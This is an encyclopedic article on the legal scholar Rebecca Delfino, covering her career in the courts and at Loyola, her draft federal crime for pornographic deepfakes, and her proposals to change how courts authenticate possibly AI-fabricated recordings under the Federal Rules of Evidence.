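# Rebecca A. Delfino: her legal career and her work on deepfakes and the courts

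## Education, court work and posts at Loyola Law School

Rebecca A. Delfino is an American legal scholar who teaches at LMU Loyola Law School, the law school of Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. Since 2019 she has written about deepfakes, first as a form of sexual abuse and later as a problem for courts. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears to be an authentic record of a person or event. In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* (2025), Delfino mentions fake confessions and false proof of a crime as possible uses. She treats ordinary software clean-up, such as sharpening a security video, differently because it works on footage of a real event.

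People read her mainly for her proposals to change the rules of evidence. The federal judiciary posted *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* as a formal suggestion to its Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules on what evidence federal courts may admit. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, cited Delfino's work as one of two academic examples when it summarised the long debate over whether courts need to act on deepfakes.

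Almost all of the biographical information about Delfino comes from her or her school, through a faculty page, the school's announcements of her 2025 appointment, her August 2024 CV and a long podcast interview. Outside sources confirm little beyond some of her recent job titles. The accounts agree on the outline of her career but conflict on several details, for which the CV is usually the best guide because it gives dates.

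### From school teaching to law practice

Delfino earned a bachelor's degree in history from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1988, then taught elementary school for a year in South Central Los Angeles. In a June 2022 podcast interview, The Portia Project's *Episode 27*, she said she left because she felt that teaching the basics did little to help with her pupils' problems at home. They had relatives under arrest and families who struggled to get services.

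She graduated from law school at the University of California, Davis, in 1992. Justia, a directory of lawyers, also says she studied international and comparative law at Cambridge in 1990. By her own account, she loved law school but disliked her summer at a law firm, where nobody explained how her assignments fitted together and few of the partners were women. She thought about quitting and going back to elementary teaching. But she had already agreed to clerk for a judge after graduation and didn't want to let him down, so she took the clerkship.

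Delfino clerked for Cliff Young of the Nevada Supreme Court. A clerkship is a paid job, usually lasting a year or two, in which a recent law graduate does research and drafting for a judge. Delfino credits hers with leading to every job she has had since.

Delfino almost certainly held one judicial clerkship, with Young, and an externship with William Shubb, a federal trial judge in the Eastern District of California. LMU Loyola Law School's faculty page lists both as "judicial clerkships," apparently in a loose sense. In her CV, Delfino calls the work for Shubb an externship, a student placement that is typically unpaid, and dates it from January to May 1992, during her last months of law school. The biography that accompanies the podcast also places the work during law school, and in the interview she talks about a single clerkship. Lawyers would notice the difference because employers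 value clerkships highly, especially federal ones.

Delfino worked at Kirkland & Ellis from 1993 to 1995 and at the firm now called Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan from 1995 to 1997. Both are large firms that handle business disputes. She worked on intellectual property, construction defect and employment cases, and on some white-collar criminal defence. She often joined a case in the middle and never saw how it ended. In the interview she recalled that her wish to write and teach grew after "about 6 or 7 years", though the CV lists only four years at the two firms combined.

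### Seventeen years at the Court of Appeal

In 1997 Delfino became a staff attorney at the California Court of Appeal, in Division Seven of the Second Appellate District, which sits in Los Angeles. She stayed until 2014 and finished as a "Lead Senior Appellate Attorney". The Court of Appeal ranks between California's trial courts and its Supreme Court. A panel of three justices reads the trial record, hears argument from the lawyers and decides whether the trial court made an error that calls for a different result, without retrying the case.

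A staff attorney does much of the reading and drafting behind that decision. MC Sungaila, the appellate lawyer who hosts The Portia Project, described these attorneys as career clerks because California's appeals courts rely almost entirely on permanent lawyers for work that recent graduates do elsewhere for a short term. Division Seven was hiring for the same kind of job in May 2026. California Courts' *Appellate Court Attorney* (2026), the job notice, lists the duties as reviewing the lawyers' briefs and the trial record, researching the law, drafting memoranda and proposed opinions, and recommending how the court should resolve the legal issues. The notice appeared long after Delfino left, but it matches what she has described.

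The main product is the bench memorandum, an internal document that prepares the judges for oral argument. Klarfeld and McGinley (2019), in *The Appellate Court Bench Memorandum*, a handout for Georgetown law students, contrast it with a brief. A lawyer writes a brief to win, while the writer of a bench memorandum has to give a fair account of both sides and then recommend a result. The usual order is:

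1. the legal issues on appeal
2. what happened in the lower court
3. the facts
4. the standard of review
5. the analysis
6. the recommendation

The standard of review can settle a case because it determines how much deference the appeals court owes the trial judge. The court decides some questions afresh. On others, it asks only whether the trial judge abused his or her discretion, so a ruling can stand even if the appeals judges would have decided differently.

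One of the handout's examples concerns a man convicted of burglary who had to wear a leg restraint during his trial, after the sheriff received a note about a plan to help him escape. The issue in the memorandum is whether the trial court abused its discretion and denied him a fair trial. The memorandum recommends upholding the conviction, on the ground that the restraint was needed and no milder measure would have been enough. The judges may disagree with the recommendation. Before making it, the writer is supposed to check the lawyers' factual claims against the record and search for cases that neither side cited.

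According to the California Court of Appeal's *Tentative Opinion Program*, every court of appeal in the state prepares a bench memorandum before oral argument. The memorandum is often a draft opinion, which often becomes the court's final opinion with few or no changes. The name of the staff attorney who wrote the draft never appears on the opinion. Delfino called staff lawyers part of the "shadow court". She said the anonymity hadn't bothered her, though she later found it satisfying to publish under her own name.

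The school's faculty page lists over 900 bench memoranda and legal opinions by Delfino. Her CV lists more than 800 appeals and writ proceedings (a writ proceeding asks a higher court to step in, often before the lower court has finished), and the podcast biography lists more than 800 memoranda and draft opinions. The faculty page and CV could both be correct, since one appeal can produce more than one document. The faculty page and podcast figures are harder to reconcile because both count documents, unless one is older or more rounded. Nobody outside the court could check any of these figures, because the drafts are internal and unsigned. Whether counted by case or by document, she handled about one a week for seventeen years.

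The job shaped her scholarship. She kept a folder of legal questions that came up in cases and that no scholar seemed to have written about, and her first couple of articles as a full-time professor came from it. She told Sungaila that her subjects, which range from immigration to opioids to deepfakes, all involve a crisis for which the law ought to have an answer. She traces that outlook to the court, where a judge has to decide the case and she never told one that no answer existed. That training probably helps explain why she responded to a new kind of fake evidence by drafting a rule.

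Alongside her court job, Delfino did unpaid work for the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the county's trial court. From 1999 to 2014 she was an arbitrator, hearing civil disputes over smaller sums that the court had sent to arbitration. From 2006 to 2015 she also heard small claims and traffic cases as a temporary judge, a role filled by practising lawyers who volunteer. Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court seeks temporary judges* lists the requirements in one call for applicants as ten years' bar membership and training in courtroom conduct, judicial ethics and the relevant area of law. On the same page, LMU Loyola Law School credits her with 100 arbitrations in one place and more than 100 matters of all kinds, including her small claims cases, in another.

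California's chief justice also appointed her to two bodies that work on access to the courts. She served on an advisory committee on access and fairness from 2011 to 2014 and on the State Bar's Legal Services Trust Fund Commission from 2017 to 2021.

### Posts at Loyola

Delfino began teaching at Loyola in 1999 as an adjunct, a part-time teacher who usually has another job. She kept the court post for another fifteen years. Several of her Loyola roles overlapped:

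| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1999–2014 | Adjunct professor |
| 2006–2025 | Faculty director of the moot court program |
| 2014–2019 | Associate clinical professor |
| 2014–2022 | Director of field placements |
| 2019–2025 | Clinical professor |
| 2022–2025 | Associate dean for clinical programs and experiential learning |
| 2025– | Associate professor, tenure line |

In moot court, students write briefs and argue an appeal before people playing the judges, usually in competition with other schools. Delfino ran the program for nineteen years, eight of them while still working full-time for the court, and built a summer "boot camp" in legal writing and oral argument. She also wrote a textbook with Dan Selmi, *Principles of Appellate Advocacy*, and Wolters Kluwer published the second edition in 2021. In the podcast interview, she advised writers to spend equal time researching, outlining and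 revising. Once they have a draft, she suggested, they should note the point of each paragraph in the margin and compare the result with the original outline. She also tells students to remember that a judge may be reading on a train, as one of her judges did on the line from Long Beach to downtown Los Angeles.

Delfino moved to full-time teaching in July 2014. As director of field placements, she ran the program that gives students credit for working in places such as courts and law offices. According to the school's faculty page, she spent "a decade" as clinical professor and field placement director before becoming associate dean, but based on the dates, it was at most eight years.

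As associate dean from 2022 to 2025, she oversaw the school's 21 live-client clinics, in which students represent real people under a lawyer's supervision. She also oversaw the legal skills courses and field placements. According to LMU Newsroom, she worked with the school and the university on curriculum, academic policy, faculty development and budgets. The post was largely administrative, but she published three law review articles on deepfakes in court during her term.

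In 2025 she left the deanship and moved from the clinical faculty to the tenure line. US law schools generally hire clinical faculty to teach practical skills, often on renewable contracts. They expect tenure-line faculty to publish research, and those posts lead to tenure, which gives strong protection against dismissal. Loyola Law School advertised a different associate clinical professorship as a non-tenure-track job with a first term of two years and renewable terms of five years after that, though Delfino's own contract may have differed. The difference in job security can also be smaller than the labels suggest. The accreditation standard quoted in ABA Journal's *Legal ed section takes a pass on changing tenure provision in accreditation* required schools to offer full-time clinical teachers security "reasonably similar to tenure".

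The evidence is mixed on whether her move was unusual, and no source calls it that. Columbia Law School's guidelines for clinical appointments (2017) let clinical teachers apply at any time to change to tenure-track status, so at least one other school has a formal route. Their scholarship then counts in the decision. But *Clinical Legal Education and the Replication of Hierarchy* describes a trend in tenure-track hiring towards advanced degrees and research fellowships and away from long experience in practice. Delfino has no degree beyond the ordinary law degree, and she came to full-time teaching after more than twenty years in practice and at the courts. By the article's account, that makes her an unusual tenure-line appointment, although she had already been publishing steadily for years.

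The change also caused some confusion about her title. Delfino signed her February 2025 proposal as associate dean and "Professor of Law", and a few months later LMU Newsroom announced her as an associate professor of law. The new rank is on a different track, so it is not a demotion, though it may look like one. Her faculty page calls the post "tenure-track", which normally means that the holder does not yet have tenure. *The End of Reality?*, published in December 2025 by NAPCO, an association of court leaders, still listed her as associate dean. The school's page showed her in the tenure-track post in June 2026, and there is no sign of a later change.

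## From opioids and immigration to a federal crime of pornographic deepfakes

Delfino came to deepfakes from criminal procedure and immigration law, and she kept working on other subjects for several years afterwards. Her earliest law review article on LMU Loyola Law School's list, published in 2017, deals with successive prosecutions, in which more than one government tries the same person for one offense. The US Constitution bars a second trial for the same offense, but the Supreme Court treats each state and the federal government as separate authorities, so both can prosecute. California gives defendants more protection. The article's title presents the state's approach as a possible "Goldilocks Zone", presumably neither too strict nor too lenient. The topic may well have come from the folder of unstudied questions she kept at the Court of Appeal.

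Her 2018 article used the example of unaccompanied immigrant children to examine equal protection in what she called the "Age of Trump". Equal protection is the constitutional rule that government must treat people in similar situations alike.

Delfino's work on deepfakes and opioids then overlapped. In May 2019 she published a newspaper column on the dangers of deepfakes. That October she presented a draft opioid statute at a conference at New York University, and a few weeks later her first long article on deepfakes appeared. The two opioid articles followed in 2021 and 2022, by which time she was also giving talks on deepfake evidence.

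In both her 2019 deepfake article and her 2021 opioid article, Delfino responded to a new harm by drafting a new federal crime. Her 2021 proposal, the Prescription Abuse Prevention Act, would have made it easier to prosecute doctors who overprescribe controlled drugs. A year later, in *A New Prescription for the Opioid Epidemic*, she turned to drug companies and their executives. She put the epidemic's toll at more than 700,000 deaths over twenty years.

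Capodilupo and Rich (2023) replied to Delfino's 2021 proposal in *The Misinformed & Misguided Prescription Abuse Prevention Act*. They accept that the crisis is severe but dispute many of the statistics she used to justify the law. Capodilupo returned to the subject in the libertarian magazine Reason, where *The Fight To Criminalize Opioid Prescribing* warns that restricting legal prescriptions pushes patients in pain towards more dangerous drugs on the black market. He also wrote that nobody had introduced a bill citing her proposal. Capodilupo is a committed opponent, but his warning is serious because opioid prescriptions can both feed addiction and treat genuine pain. Criminalizing pornographic deepfakes carries a different risk, since a badly drafted law could punish lawful speech.

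### The case for a federal crime

*Pornographic Deepfakes* (Delfino, 2019), an article in the Fordham Law Review, discusses face-swapping, which puts one person's face on another person's body in a sexual image or video. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first well-known examples, with celebrities' faces, in late 2017. A free program called FakeApp soon let people without technical training make their own if they had a reasonably powerful graphics card, a video and hundreds of photographs of the target. Celebrities were the easiest targets, but an ordinary person's social media account could supply enough pictures.

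Delfino reviewed existing criminal laws and found that none fully covered pornographic deepfakes. Stalking laws often require a threat, a fear of injury or repeated conduct, so they might not cover a single upload, even if it went viral. Impersonation laws usually require a further aim, such as fraud. Laws against revenge porn, the sharing of genuine intimate images without consent, came closer, but many applied only if the victim had reasonably expected the image to stay private, which a victim can't have expected of an image someone else invented.

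Two federal bills had expired in Congress by then. The ENOUGH Act of 2017 dealt with revenge porn but excluded simulated images. The Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018 covered deepfakes, but only if the maker or distributor meant to assist another crime or civil wrong. Delfino used an example from the law professor Orin Kerr to show the flaw in that condition. A woman puts her own face on a clip of a Trump rally and hands out copies at a party loud enough to be a legal nuisance. She might be guilty under the bill, while someone who posts a pornographic deepfake with no further unlawful aim might not be.

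Delfino also doubted that lawsuits would be enough, because they are expensive, many creators cannot pay damages, and victims may not want their names in public records. She wrote that civil plaintiffs must sue in their own names, but courts sometimes allow pseudonyms. Her point about damages is harder to answer, because a creator with no assets has little to fear from a lawsuit but can still go to prison.

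She favored a federal law mostly for practical reasons. A creator may live in one state and the victim in another, and police may be reluctant to pursue someone who lives where the conduct is legal. A national law would protect everyone equally and bring in the FBI and the Justice Department. She also thought it would signal that the harm was serious and encourage search engines and websites to act voluntarily.

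Delfino's more technical reason for proposing a federal crime was Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It blocks state criminal charges against a site over users' posts, but it doesn't apply to federal criminal law. A state with a strong deepfake law could therefore be unable to use it against the site that hosts the videos. This is a good argument for federal action against websites, but a weaker one for federal action against individuals, because Section 230 doesn't stop a state from prosecuting the person who uploaded a video.

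One of Delfino's premises, that "No state currently criminalizes deepfakes", was already wrong when the article appeared. Virginia had extended its revenge porn law to faked images months earlier, from July 1, 2019. Virginia's offense was a misdemeanor and much narrower than the one she proposed, applying only to people who maliciously shared or sold such an image in order to coerce, harass or intimidate. Delfino examined only California, Texas, Florida and New York in detail. The article also gives three different counts of states with revenge porn laws (38, 41 and 46), which suggests that she updated the survey unevenly before publication. Her mistake about Virginia does little damage to her argument, since nearly every other state still had no law like Virginia's.

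Delfino called the article the first to focus on the law of pornographic deepfakes and propose legislation. It cites an earlier student article by Douglas Harris on the same subject, so it could be the first only in offering a draft statute.

### What the draft would punish

Delfino called her proposal the Pornographic Deepfake Criminalization Act and built it from parts of the two failed bills. She introduced the problem with a modern version of *Othello*. Desdemona lets Othello take ordinary photographs of her, but never nude ones. After they break up, he uses a phone app to put her face on an actress's body in a pornographic video, then posts it on social media with Desdemona's contact details. The police tell her he has broken no law. They also doubt that she is a victim, because she didn't own the photographs and he used only her face.

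Under the draft, a prosecutor would have to prove five things:

1. Othello knowingly used a means of interstate commerce to create or distribute the video. Posting it on the internet is enough.
2. The video is a pornographic deepfake. It must look authentic to a reasonable observer and show either sexually explicit conduct or nudity of the kind the draft lists. A crude paste-up that fooled nobody would fall outside the definition.
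3. He knew that a person shown in it had not consented to this use of her image, or he recklessly disregarded the possibility. Desdemona agreed to holiday photographs, and he knew she had agreed to nothing more.
4. He knew of the harm that distribution could cause, or recklessly disregarded it. His motive was revenge, and he added her contact details, so this would be easy to show.
5. He had no objectively reasonable belief that distributing the video touched on a matter of public concern. Nothing in the story supports such a belief.

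Othello would face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten for a repeat offense or if the deepfake shows a minor. The draft also covers threats to commit the offense, even if the person making them demands nothing. A court could order Othello to destroy the video, order websites to take it down, and order Othello to pay Desdemona.

Neither of the police's objections would matter, since the offense doesn't depend on who owns the photographs or whose body appears. The prosecutor also wouldn't need to show that Othello wanted to hurt Desdemona or that she suffered. Delfino didn't require proof of actual harm because that requirement makes victims expose more of their private lives in court. Civil liberties groups had argued that such a crime needs proof of intent to harm, and she proposed requiring knowledge or recklessness as a compromise.

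Delfino's most unusual choice was to count the actress as a victim too. The actress agreed to make the original film but probably never agreed to appear with someone else's face. Counting her as a victim follows from Delfino's view that the wrong is using a person sexually without consent. Oddly, it also means that Desdemona could be the offender if she had put her own face on the actress's body.

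The draft would also make a website liable if it solicited unlawful content or distributed it "knowingly or with reckless disregard". Delfino had criticised the 2018 bill because its liability for distributors might lead platforms to delete legitimate material hastily. Her own draft would give platforms at least as much reason to delete too much, because recklessness is easier to prove than the 2018 bill's requirement of actual knowledge that the item was a deepfake.

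### The free-speech problem

The First Amendment protects a good deal of false and offensive expression, so a law against convincing fakes needs a justification beyond the fact that they are false. One of Delfino's two answers to this objection was an exception for matters of public concern, which she included in the draft. Several states had similar exceptions in their revenge porn laws.

Her other answer was to define the material as obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Under *Miller v. California*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision, a work is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient (unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

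But Delfino didn't put the *Miller* test in her draft statute. The draft covers any deepfake that shows genitals or a woman's nipples, whether or not the image is patently offensive and whatever its artistic or political value. *Miller* could support a narrower law, or some prosecutions under hers, but it can't justify the draft as a whole.

She also suggested that if criminal laws can protect medical and financial privacy, they can protect the victims of deepfakes. Courts in Vermont and Illinois had relied heavily on privacy when they upheld revenge porn laws. But earlier in the same article she conceded that pornographic deepfakes don't raise the same privacy concerns, because they expose no real intimate details. Her stronger argument is probably that viewers may believe the video is real, which harms the person shown. This resembles the argument for defamation law, which has long coexisted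 with the First Amendment.

None of this works well for a deepfake that someone makes and never shares. If Othello had kept the video on his phone, the draft would still make him a criminal, but he would have deceived no viewers. The public-concern exception wouldn't help him, because it concerns distribution and he distributed nothing. Obscenity law is also a poor fit, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state cannot punish a person merely for possessing obscene material at home. Making a video is different from possessing it, so *Stanley* doesn't settle the question, but Delfino would need a separate argument for punishing private creation, and the article doesn't include one.

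The Regulatory Review's *Reckoning With the Rise of Deepfakes* (2025) summarises an article by Clare McGlynn and Rüya Toparlak, who work in Britain and Switzerland. They call the making of sexual deepfakes a "new voyeurism" and regard it as harmful even if the victim never learns of it, because it uses a person's likeness sexually without consent. This is a better moral case for Delfino's creation offense than her own article makes. An American court would still have to decide whether that harm justifies punishing someone for making an image they keep private.

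### Testimony in Maryland and Australia

In *Testimony of Professor Rebecca Delfino on Deepfakes* (2023), a written statement to the Maryland General Assembly, Delfino supported a task force of experts. She reported that an AI bot had produced fake nude images of more than 680,000 women by October 2020, often from a single photograph of each. The process she had described a year earlier required hundreds of photographs.

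She was more cautious about free speech than she had been in 2019. She called the First Amendment "a significant challenge" and said any law would need checking word by word. She also cited good uses of deepfakes, including satire, film, museum tours and live translation, as a reason to consult widely before regulating.

A year later, in *Testimony of Professor Rebecca Delfino on Deepfakes* (2024), she asked Maryland for more, calling for both criminal penalties and a right for victims to sue. She cited a count of at least 244,625 videos uploaded over seven years to the 35 main sites for deepfake pornography. Neither statement names the bill she was supporting.

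In the 2023 statement, Delfino said that only Virginia and California had laws specifically on deepfake pornography. By January 2024 she counted ten states. California's law let victims sue, but legislators had removed the criminal penalties its sponsors first proposed. The increase from two states to ten probably overstates the pace of change, because the earlier count missed a criminal law that Florida passed in 2022.

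Most of the states on her 2024 list had widened their definition of revenge porn to include deepfakes, although she had argued in 2019 that deepfakes needed a separate statute because the revenge porn laws of the time didn't fit them. She also told Maryland that the federal government now criminalised revenge porn, which was premature. Congress had given victims a right to sue in 2022 but didn't make revenge porn a general federal crime until 2025.

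In July 2024 Delfino testified to an Australian Senate committee while parliament was considering the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024, which it passed that August. Under the law, a person who sends real or fake sexual material of an adult online without consent faces up to six years in prison, or up to seven if they also made or altered it. The law does not criminalize making the material without sending it.

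### What Congress did

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. It resembles Delfino's draft in several places but is narrower and has lighter penalties.

| | Delfino's 2019 draft | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
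| Conduct | Creating, distributing or threatening to do so | Publishing online or threatening to do so |
| Victims | The person whose face appears and the person whose body appears | An identifiable person |
| Mental state | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the lack of consent and the possible harm | Knowing publication; for adult victims, also intent to harm or actual harm |
| Longest prison term | 5 years, or 10 for repeat offenses or minors | 2 years, or 3 for minors |
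| Removal | A court may order it | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |

Othello would be guilty under the act for posting the video, and his wish for revenge would help prove that he intended harm. He would not be guilty if he had only kept the video on his phone. The act would probably not protect the actress, because her face doesn't appear and the act excludes what a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting.

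Congress went further than Delfino with the removal rule. Her draft relied on court orders, which take time and usually require someone to find the culprit first. Under the act, Desdemona could write directly to the platform. The 48-hour deadline also gives platforms a reason to delete material before investigating the complaint, which was Delfino's worry about the 2018 bill.

The Justice Department prosecutes the crime, while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Platforms had a year to prepare, so that duty took effect on May 19, 2026. There is no evidence that Congress drew on Delfino's draft. Both texts have an exception for matters of public concern, but she took hers from the ENOUGH Act, so the two more likely share a source in earlier bills.

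The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. Writing about the bill in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, Aikey (2026) counts such images among the most troubling results of advances in AI. The Senate passed a version in July 2024, but it expired without a vote in the House. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Because the sum is fixed, victims wouldn't have to prove their losses, but this doesn't address Delfino's objection that many creators couldn't pay.

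Delfino has also written a chapter on deepfakes and criminal law for an Oxford Handbook, which apparently has not been published. The law school's list of her publications did not include the chapter in June 2026. It may belong to Garrett (2027), *The Oxford Handbook of AI and Criminal Justice*, which Duke University lists as accepted for publication in 2027.

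## Should the judge or the jury decide whether a recording is fake?

After writing about deepfakes as a crime, Delfino addressed deepfakes offered as evidence in lawsuits in *Deepfakes on Trial*, a 2023 article in the Hastings Law Journal. She proposed that the judge alone decide whether an audiovisual recording is genuine. US federal courts now leave most of that decision to the jury.

### The present rule

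A party that offers a recording must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who prepares the Advisory Committee's drafts as its reporter, gives an example in his 2024 essay *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A woman suing over sexual harassment offers an offensive email that she says her supervisor sent. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that he sent it. If so, the jury sees the email and decides for itself whether he did.

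Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet the standard. A witness can testify that a video shows what she saw, an expert can compare a disputed item with a genuine one, or the proponent can point to distinctive contents. Any one of these can be enough, and the jury resolves any remaining doubts.

Rule 104 divides decisions about evidence between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether a conversation with a lawyer was privileged, and must find the necessary facts more likely than not. Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true, like the supervisor's email, and the judge checks only that a jury could reasonably find that fact. This lower standard makes sense for most evidence, because jurors will ignore an email they decide is fake, and it will do little harm. It works less well for deepfakes, because jurors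 may not realise that a recording is fake and so won't know to ignore it.

### Delfino's two versions

Delfino's 2023 draft would have moved all audiovisual evidence from Rule 104(b) to Rule 104(a). As Capra summarises it, the judge would hold a hearing before trial and admit a recording that was more likely than not authentic. The judge would then tell jurors to accept it as authentic and not to doubt it merely because deepfakes exist. Lawyers would not be allowed to argue to the jury that it was fake. Delfino wanted to keep jurors from believing a deepfake or rejecting a real video because they had learned to distrust all video.

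Capra thought the draft was too broad, since courts have handled video evidence for about a century and most of it raises no suspicion. He also objected that the draft never stated the more-likely-than-not standard and told proponents to follow Rule 901(b), whose examples courts apply under the lower standard. A judge could have read it as changing very little. He suggested a compromise in which the judge would apply the higher standard but the jury could still disbelieve the recording, as it can disbelieve an expert witness.

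In February 2025 Delfino narrowed her proposal in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, which U.S. Courts lists as suggestion 25-EV-A. Under the new version, the party disputing a recording would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that someone had used generative AI to manipulate or fabricate it. A bare accusation would not be enough, so most recordings would stay under the present rule.

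Delfino says that a challenger must bring expert testimony, forensic evidence or an analysis by detection software, but the text of her rule doesn't require any of these. A good reason not to add them is that ordinary evidence can also expose a fake. Capra gives the example of a witness who says that a video shows him at a bank on a day when he was in the hospital.

If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must authenticate the recording under Rule 901(b) and provide "additional proof establishing its reliability". Delfino argues that the usual methods are too weak on their own. An eyewitness may not notice that AI has altered a video, and a forger can change a file's metadata, which records when and how someone made it. She compares the extra requirement to the reliability test for expert testimony. But she doesn't say how much more proof a proponent needs, or what happens if the proponent's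 only proof is one witness whom the judge believes.

Finally, the judge decides under Rule 104(a) whether to admit the recording. It is unclear whether jurors could still decide that an admitted recording is fake. Delfino says the revision gives the court the final decision on authenticity, but its text covers only admissibility. She also suggests telling jurors that the judge's role is not to determine "the ultimate truth of the evidence", which implies that jurors could still reject the recording.

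Delfino limited her rule to generative AI in response to the criticism of her first draft's scope. She worried that rival drafts using the broader term "artificial intelligence" would also cover ordinary clean-up software. But under the narrower term, a challenger who can prove that a video is fake, but not that generative AI produced it, would not trigger her rule. The distinction may also be hard to apply, because some enhancement software fills in missing detail with generated pixels.

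### One disputed video under five rules

Suppose Maria sues a bar, claiming its doorman punched her. Her friend Ben says he filmed the punch on his phone but has since lost the phone, so the only copy is the one he sent Maria. He testifies that the video shows what he saw. The bar says the video is a deepfake. It has time sheets that put the doorman elsewhere and an analyst who found signs of AI generation around the doorman's face. The judge thinks a reasonable jury could believe either side but finds the video slightly more likely to be fake than real.

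Under the present rule, Ben's testimony is enough to admit the video. The jury also hears about the time sheets and the analyst's findings, then decides whether the video is real. Under Delfino's 2023 draft, the judge would exclude the video. If the judge had instead found it slightly more likely to be real than fake, the jurors would have been instructed to accept it as real, and the bar's lawyer couldn't have argued to them that it was fake. A judge who was barely convinced could therefore settle the main dispute in the case. In a criminal trial, the same instruction could stop a defendant from contesting the main proof of guilt before the jury.

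Under the 2025 revision, the bar has shown enough to require Maria to respond. Ben's testimony might satisfy Rule 901(b), but she would also need further evidence, such as footage from another camera. Without it, the judge would probably exclude the video, perhaps even after finding Ben entirely believable.

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who teaches at Duke, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed another version of Rule 901(c). In the wording Delfino quotes, the bar must show that a jury could reasonably find that AI was used to alter or fabricate the video. Maria must then show that the video's value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the bar. This test is hard to apply here because a video of the punch is powerful proof if it is real and very damaging if it is fake. The judge would probably have to estimate whether it is real, although the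 rule doesn't specify how sure the judge must be.

Capra's version, the reporter's amendment, keeps the same first step but replaces the balancing test with a requirement that Maria show the video is more likely than not authentic. She would narrowly fail.

| Rule | What the bar must show first | What Maria must then show | If the judge admits the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | Nothing | A reasonable jury could find it genuine | The jury decides whether it is genuine |
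| Delfino, 2023 | Nothing | It is more likely than not genuine | The jury must accept it as genuine |
| Delfino, 2025 | Enough evidence to support a finding of manipulation or fabrication by generative AI | Authentication and additional proof of reliability | Unclear |
| Grimm and Grossman | A jury reasonably could find alteration or fabrication by AI | Its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect | The jury can still reject it |
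| Reporter's amendment | A jury reasonably could find alteration or fabrication by AI | It is more likely than not genuine | The jury can still reject it |

If the bar had called the recording a deepfake without offering any evidence, the present rule would still apply to Maria under Delfino's revision and both rival versions.

### Are judges better at this than jurors?

Delfino's argument that the judge should decide starts from the claim that ordinary people are bad at spotting deepfakes. In 2023 she relied on *Fooled Twice*, an experiment published in 2021 by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, in which participants tried to tell deepfakes from real footage. According to Delfino, the participants consistently failed to detect the fakes, even after training in what to look for, and were overconfident about their ability.

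For the revision, she added a 2024 review by Alena Birrer and Natascha Just of the University of Zurich, which covered 22 experiments on how well people and software detect deepfakes. According to Delfino, people identified deepfakes correctly 63.3% of the time on average. That is better than the roughly 50% they would score by guessing on a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, but not reliable enough for a trial.

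Those figures come from older deepfakes and may overstate how well people can spot current ones. The IBTimes UK headline *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reflects growing concern. Delfino's first premise is therefore probably stronger now than when she wrote. But better fakes also weaken her next premise, that judges would do a better job.

Her evidence for that premise comes mostly from research on other kinds of reasoning. In one study, 15% of judges accepted a fallacious argument about mitochondrial DNA evidence, compared with 49% of mock jurors. This difference supports having judges decide technical questions, but following an argument about DNA is a different skill from noticing that a face is fake.

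Another study she cites tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials. They were as prone as laypeople to several biases, including anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it; hindsight bias, in which an event seems more predictable once it has happened; and egocentric bias, a tendency to overrate oneself. The last is worrying here because many people in the deepfake experiments overrated their detection skills. The judges were less influenced than laypeople by how a question was framed, and less likely to judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype.

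Delfino writes that newer research on detecting deepfakes confirms that judges are better suited than jurors to decide whether a recording is fake. As she describes it, that research doesn't compare judges with jurors, and neither do the older detection results she cites. None of the studies she cites on judicial reasoning tests judges on deepfakes.

She has a better argument about training. In the review, telling people about common flaws in deepfakes or paying them for correct answers didn't help, and immediate feedback helped only a little. Detailed walkthroughs of examples worked best. Trials rarely have time for that, but a judge could take one course and use it in many cases. But a judge who learned to spot the flaws in one generation of deepfakes might be falsely confident about the next. Detection software might help more, though its mistakes sometimes led participants in the experiments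 to change their answers.

One result in the review even favors juries. People were better at detecting deepfakes of someone of their own age, gender or race, and a jury is more likely than a single judge to include someone who resembles the person in the video.

Delfino's strongest argument is that a judge can hear from experts before the jurors see the video, and jurors may find it hard to forget a video they later learn is fake. This argument doesn't require judges to be better than jurors at spotting fakes. Courts already use the same reasoning for confessions. The judge decides whether a confession was voluntary, because jurors might believe a coerced one and be unable to ignore it. Judges also screen scientific testimony, partly because jurors may struggle to evaluate it.

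Some of Delfino's support for this argument is weaker. She cites one 2005 study as evidence that judges can disregard inadmissible information in some contexts, but elsewhere in the paper she cites it as evidence that they struggle to. She also lists past misconduct among the facts that judges decide before the jury hears about them, but in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the lower Rule 104(b) standard to that kind of evidence. Her examples of confessions and expert testimony are stronger, but they only support letting judges screen evidence, not letting them also forbid the jury to doubt it.

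### Capra's and Pfefferkorn's objections

Capra feared that the 2023 draft would confuse juries. Jurors would decide whether a diary or a telephone call was authentic but would have to accept the judge's word on a video. They might well judge the video anyway, which would be worse than the present system because they would not have heard the evidence from the pretrial hearing.

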